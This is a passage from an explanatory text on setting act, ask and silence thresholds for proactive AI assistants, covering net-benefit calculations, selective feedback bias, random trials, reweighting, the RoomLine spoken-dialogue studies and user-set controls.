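| Always act | 0 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −9.50 |
| X | **0.28** | 0.08 | −0.52 | −3.52 |
| Y | 0.19 | **0.18** | **0.15** | 0 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Policy X is better than Y only when *L*/*B* is below about 1.5. Between 1.5 and 20, Y is the best of the four policies. Two designers who estimate the ratio at 3 and 10 can therefore both choose Y without agreeing on the ratio.

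X and Y take the same actions in every column, but an agent that compares a probability with the threshold acts less often as the threshold rises. The designer therefore has to recount its right and wrong actions at each value of *p**. The curve then also shows poor calibration. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* uses the example of dividing every predicted risk of cancer by ten. The ranking of patients, and so the AUROC, stays the same, but a patient whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and may refuse a biopsy.

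The guide warns against using the curve to choose a threshold. Some researchers find the range where their model does best and then recommend a threshold from that range. The designer should first use the costs to decide which thresholds are reasonable, then check which policy has the highest net benefit across them. If the best policy changes within the reasonable range, the designer has to estimate the costs more precisely.

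The same calculation can include questions. The guide suggests asking how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one real case, and taking the reciprocal as the harm of each test. A designer willing to ask 20 questions to secure one wanted action would set the harm of each question at 1/20, or 0.05. Suppose policy Y also asks at 40 of the moments when it would have stayed silent, and users want the action at 25 of them. If users answer correctly, the questions add 25 − 40 × 0.05 = 23, and net benefit rises from 0.15 to 0.38.

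The guide also argues that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the highest expected utility, even if its lead isn't statistically significant. This is reasonable when choosing between two similar settings of a highlight, but risky when the result depends on a few errors. Policy Y made one wrong action in 100 moments, but it could easily have made four by chance, which would have cancelled its entire benefit at *L* = 5.

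### The missing feedback from silence

An assistant's log records when a user rejects an offer, but when the assistant stays silent, the log usually doesn't show whether the user wanted help. Tang and colleagues call this *selective feedback*, and it biases any threshold the assistant learns from its own logs.

Suppose *L* is 2, which makes the action threshold 0.67. If users want a certain kind of appointment in 80% of cases, adding it is worth 0.80 − 0.20 × 2 = 0.40 on average. The assistant adds the first ten and will continue only if users wanted at least seven of them. There is a 12% chance that they wanted six or fewer. The assistant would then stop adding these appointments, so it would collect no more evidence about them and never discover its mistake.

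The assistant can recover from the opposite mistake. If users want only half of these appointments but happen to want seven of the first ten, it keeps acting, and later rejections bring its estimate down toward the true rate. Because only errors toward silence persist, the learned threshold ends up too high on average.

Even recorded answers can be misleading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. On several of the company's plans, the agent now defaults to a mode that lets it work longer without interruption.

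Questions can be worth asking even when users approve 97% of the actions. If users really want 97% of them, asking is still better than acting when *L* is above about 6.6, with the usual question costs. But if they approve out of habit, they want fewer than 97%, and the questions prevent fewer errors than the designer thinks. The log looks the same in both cases, but the designer can tell which is true by reviewing a sample of approved actions with users, separately for each kind of command.

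### Trials, follow-up questions and reweighting

An assistant can check whether it is right to stay silent by occasionally asking at random when it would normally say nothing. Suppose it estimates a 0.05 probability that the user wants an appointment for each of 1,000 emails, below the silence–ask threshold of 0.11, and asks about 50 of them. If the estimate is right, the 50 questions lower total utility by only about 2.75, because a few lead to appointments users want. If users turn out to want 10 of the 50, asking about all 1,000 emails would raise utility by 0.08 each, or 80 in total. Fifty answers are barely enough to show this, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10%, just below the threshold, to 34%.

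RoomLine, a spoken-dialogue system for reserving conference rooms, ran trials of this kind. When its confidence was above 0.3, 20% of the time it chose at random between accepting what it had heard and two ways of confirming it (Bohus, *Error awareness and recovery in conversational spoken language interfaces*, 2007). Accepting a misheard time did little harm. An assistant should run trials only with questions, drafts and other reversible steps, and never with actions that need permission.

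An assistant can also get data from the questions it already asks. Bohus used callers' replies to "Is that correct?" to label what a bus-information system had heard. This labelled 33% of utterances, and 82.5% of the labels were right. A confidence model trained on these labels achieved 75% of the improvement of one trained on human labels. But the labelled utterances weren't a random sample, because the system had to ask for confirmation and get a simple reply to label one.

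The assistant could also ask afterwards, by showing the user ten emails a week that it had left alone and asking which ones deserved an appointment. This doesn't interrupt the user's work, but it takes some of their time, and the assistant has to keep a record of the emails. Hindsight also affects the answers, because a user who has just missed a meeting will say that they wanted a reminder. The ten emails should be a random sample, since choosing the emails most likely to deserve an appointment would exaggerate the number of misses.

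Reweighting helps when the log overrepresents some cases. Suppose an assistant asked users about a random 20% of emails from colleagues and 5% of emails from strangers, and has 100 answers for each group. Users wanted an appointment for 40 of the colleagues' emails and 5 of the strangers'. The raw average is 22.5%, but the answers about colleagues' emails represent 500 emails and those about strangers' emails represent 2,000. Counting each answer 5 times for colleagues and 20 times for strangers gives 300 wanted appointments out of 2,500 emails, or 12%.

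To estimate how well a different policy would have done, Tang and colleagues weight each logged result by

probability that the new policy takes the action / probability that the old policy took it.

The assistant therefore has to record the probability with which it chose each action. If the old policy never asked about strangers' emails, weighting cannot recover the missing answers. Large weights also make the estimate unstable, because one unusual reply from a stranger counts 20 times. When one intervention affects the next, the weights multiply, so a sequence of two questions that each had a 5% chance counts 400 times.

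### Learning the costs from task success

A log can sometimes be used to estimate the costs of errors as well as the probabilities. In *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) estimated how much different errors hurt users' chances of completing a task and used those estimates to set thresholds.

RoomLine rejected anything it heard with a confidence below 0.3, and the user had to try again. A higher threshold meant fewer misunderstandings but more rejections of speech it had understood correctly. In the data for Bohus's dissertation, 46 people made 449 attempts to reserve a room. A person transcribed all their speech, so Bohus knew what users had said even when the system had rejected it, whereas an assistant that stays silent has no such record of what its user wanted.

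The method has four steps.

1. For each dialogue, count how many items of information, such as a date or a room size, the system took in correctly and incorrectly per turn.
2. Fit a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of completing the reservation from these counts. Its coefficients estimate the value of a right item and the cost of a wrong one.
3. Replay the dialogues at every possible threshold and count the right and wrong items again.
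4. Choose the threshold with the highest value of right items minus the cost of wrong ones.

RoomLine had 71 dialogue states, and 449 dialogues were far too few to estimate each state separately, so Bohus grouped the states by the kind of question the system had just asked. The table's fourth column applies the formula *L*/(*B* + *L*) to the coefficients.

| Kind of question | Value of a right item | Cost of a wrong item | Threshold by formula | Fitted threshold |
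|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, such as "How may I help you?" | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Yes or no | 3.39 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Details, such as the start time | 2.53 | 3.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

For questions about details, the formula's threshold nearly matches the fitted one. For open questions, the formula would reject many answers that the fitted threshold accepts, because the confidence model was poorly calibrated. It had been trained on earlier calls, in which long utterances were usually outside the system's scope, so it gave low scores to long answers even when the system had understood them. RoomLine had wrongly rejected 17.4% of answers to open questions, compared with 2% or less for the other kinds. Fitting the threshold to results compensated for the low scores without recalibration. For yes-or-no questions, any threshold between 0 and 0.6 worked about equally well.

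Bohus projected that the new thresholds would raise task success from 82.75% to 87.16%, but didn't test them with new users, who might have spoken differently to a system that rejected less. The estimates of harm from errors are also uncertain. The estimated harm from a wrong item was clearly different from zero only for details, although fitting each half of the data separately gave the same thresholds. The regression may also exaggerate the harm of misunderstandings, because some people who were hard to understand may have done badly at the task for other reasons.

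The dissertation proposes extending the method to confirmation questions by counting right and wrong cases for each option and estimating a cost for each. An assistant's designer could fit both thresholds this way, given a measure of success such as whether the user attended the meetings they meant to. The method needs many examples of each error, so it suits highlights and drafts.

### Adjusting to one person

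A new user has no history, so the assistant has to start with data from other users. Suppose users in general want 80% of a certain kind of appointment, and the designer gives that figure the weight of 20 past cases. If a new user turns down four of the first five, the estimate becomes (16 + 1)/(20 + 5) = 0.68. This is just above the threshold of 0.67 for *L* = 2, so the assistant keeps adding these appointments. If the user has wanted only five of the first 25, the estimate falls to 0.47 and the assistant stops adding them.

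A rejection is evidence about *p* because it shows that the user didn't want the action, but it doesn't show how much harm the action did. If the assistant also raised *L* from 2 to 4 after those first four rejections, it would count the same evidence twice. The threshold would rise to 0.80, and the assistant would stop acting immediately.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined general and personal preferences in a small language model that can run on a phone. They first trained it on about 100,000 examples from 1,000 simulated people. The model then adapted to each user when that user rejected or ignored a suggestion or rated some aspect of it poorly. For aspects such as timing and autonomy, the method compares the model's internal activity on text describing what the user prefers with its activity on the response the user disliked. It then shifts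 the model's later activity toward the preferred text. The shift grows with repeated complaints and fades when they stop.

Xuan and colleagues scored every candidate moment by whether the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matched what the simulated user would accept. The match rate was 0.14 without training, 0.82 after general training and 0.88 after personal adaptation. The untrained score is a poor baseline, because reversing all the untrained model's choices would have scored 0.86. In activities that the training hadn't covered, the gain from personal adaptation was too small to distinguish from chance.

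The scores also depended heavily on which model simulated the user. The 0.88 match came from GPT-4.1, which had helped generate the training data. The match was only 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 with Llama 3.1 70B. An assistant can evidently learn a simulator's habits instead of people's preferences.

In one test, 34 people compared personalised responses with ordinary ones and preferred the personalised response 62% of the time. But the assistant had adapted to simulated users, so this doesn't show that it can adapt to real ones. Each person then rated ten interactions with an assistant that adapted to their feedback, stayed fixed, or alternated between the two. Average ratings of trust, comfort and satisfaction were higher for the adaptive assistant than for the fixed one, though each group had only about 11 people.

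This method has the same problem with silence. Users can't complain about a suggestion that never appeared, so most feedback will concern false alarms. Xuan and colleagues saw no drift toward excessive caution over 500 simulated interactions, but real users may complain more or explain less.

### Controls that users set

Users can also adjust the assistant themselves. The simplest control is a slider from "less help" to "more help", like the one Kocielnik and colleagues tested for trading misses against false alarms. A single slider works less well for an assistant that can also ask questions. Someone tired of questions may want the assistant either to act without asking or to stay silent, and "less help" covers only the second.

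Two separate controls would solve this. In the running example, a "just do it" control could double the delay cost *c*₁ from 0.2 to 0.4. This would lower the ask–act threshold from 0.82 to 0.69 and raise the silence–ask threshold only slightly, from 0.11 to 0.14. A "leave it to me" control could triple the needless-question cost *c*₀ from 0.1 to 0.3. This would raise the silence–ask threshold to 0.27 and lower the ask–act threshold only slightly, to 0.78.

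People seem to choose cautious settings when they have little experience of an agent. Participants in Yan's study chose "ask" for most of their rules, and in live meetings with Oh and colleagues' agent, people preferred that it raise its hand before speaking. These preferences change with experience. In a study of millions of interactions, described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have replaced approval with supervision, so their choice to switch off the prompts doesn't show that they've stopped caring about errors. Their interruptions also reveal unwanted actions, though only the ones they notice.

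### Checking a change and finding its cause

The best way to test a new threshold is to randomly assign some users to it and others to the old one, then compare utility over several weeks. Randomising by user is safer than randomising by email, because an annoying question in the morning can affect how a user answers a good one in the afternoon. Such trials are rare. Of 13 datasets and studies of proactive assistants that Tang and colleagues examined, three compared different policies or conditions, two measured outcomes for people, and none followed the same individuals long term.

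Between trials, patterns in the log can suggest which number to correct.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept nearly every question, and the answers never change the action | *L* is too high, or users approve out of habit | Review a sample of approvals with users; if they wanted the actions, lower *L* |
| Users reject most offers of one kind | The goal probability is too high | Recalibrate it for that kind of action |
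| Users rarely reject offers but often do the task by hand | The assistant stays silent too often | Try a few random questions below the silence–ask threshold |
| F1 is high, but users switch the assistant off | False alarms do more harm than the designer assumed | Ask users about the costs again and recalculate net benefit |
| Rejections come in clusters | Offers come too often or at bad moments | Raise *c*₀ after each rejection and wait for a break in the work |
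| The learned threshold rises month after month | The assistant learns only from visible rejections | Restart random trials and reweight the log |
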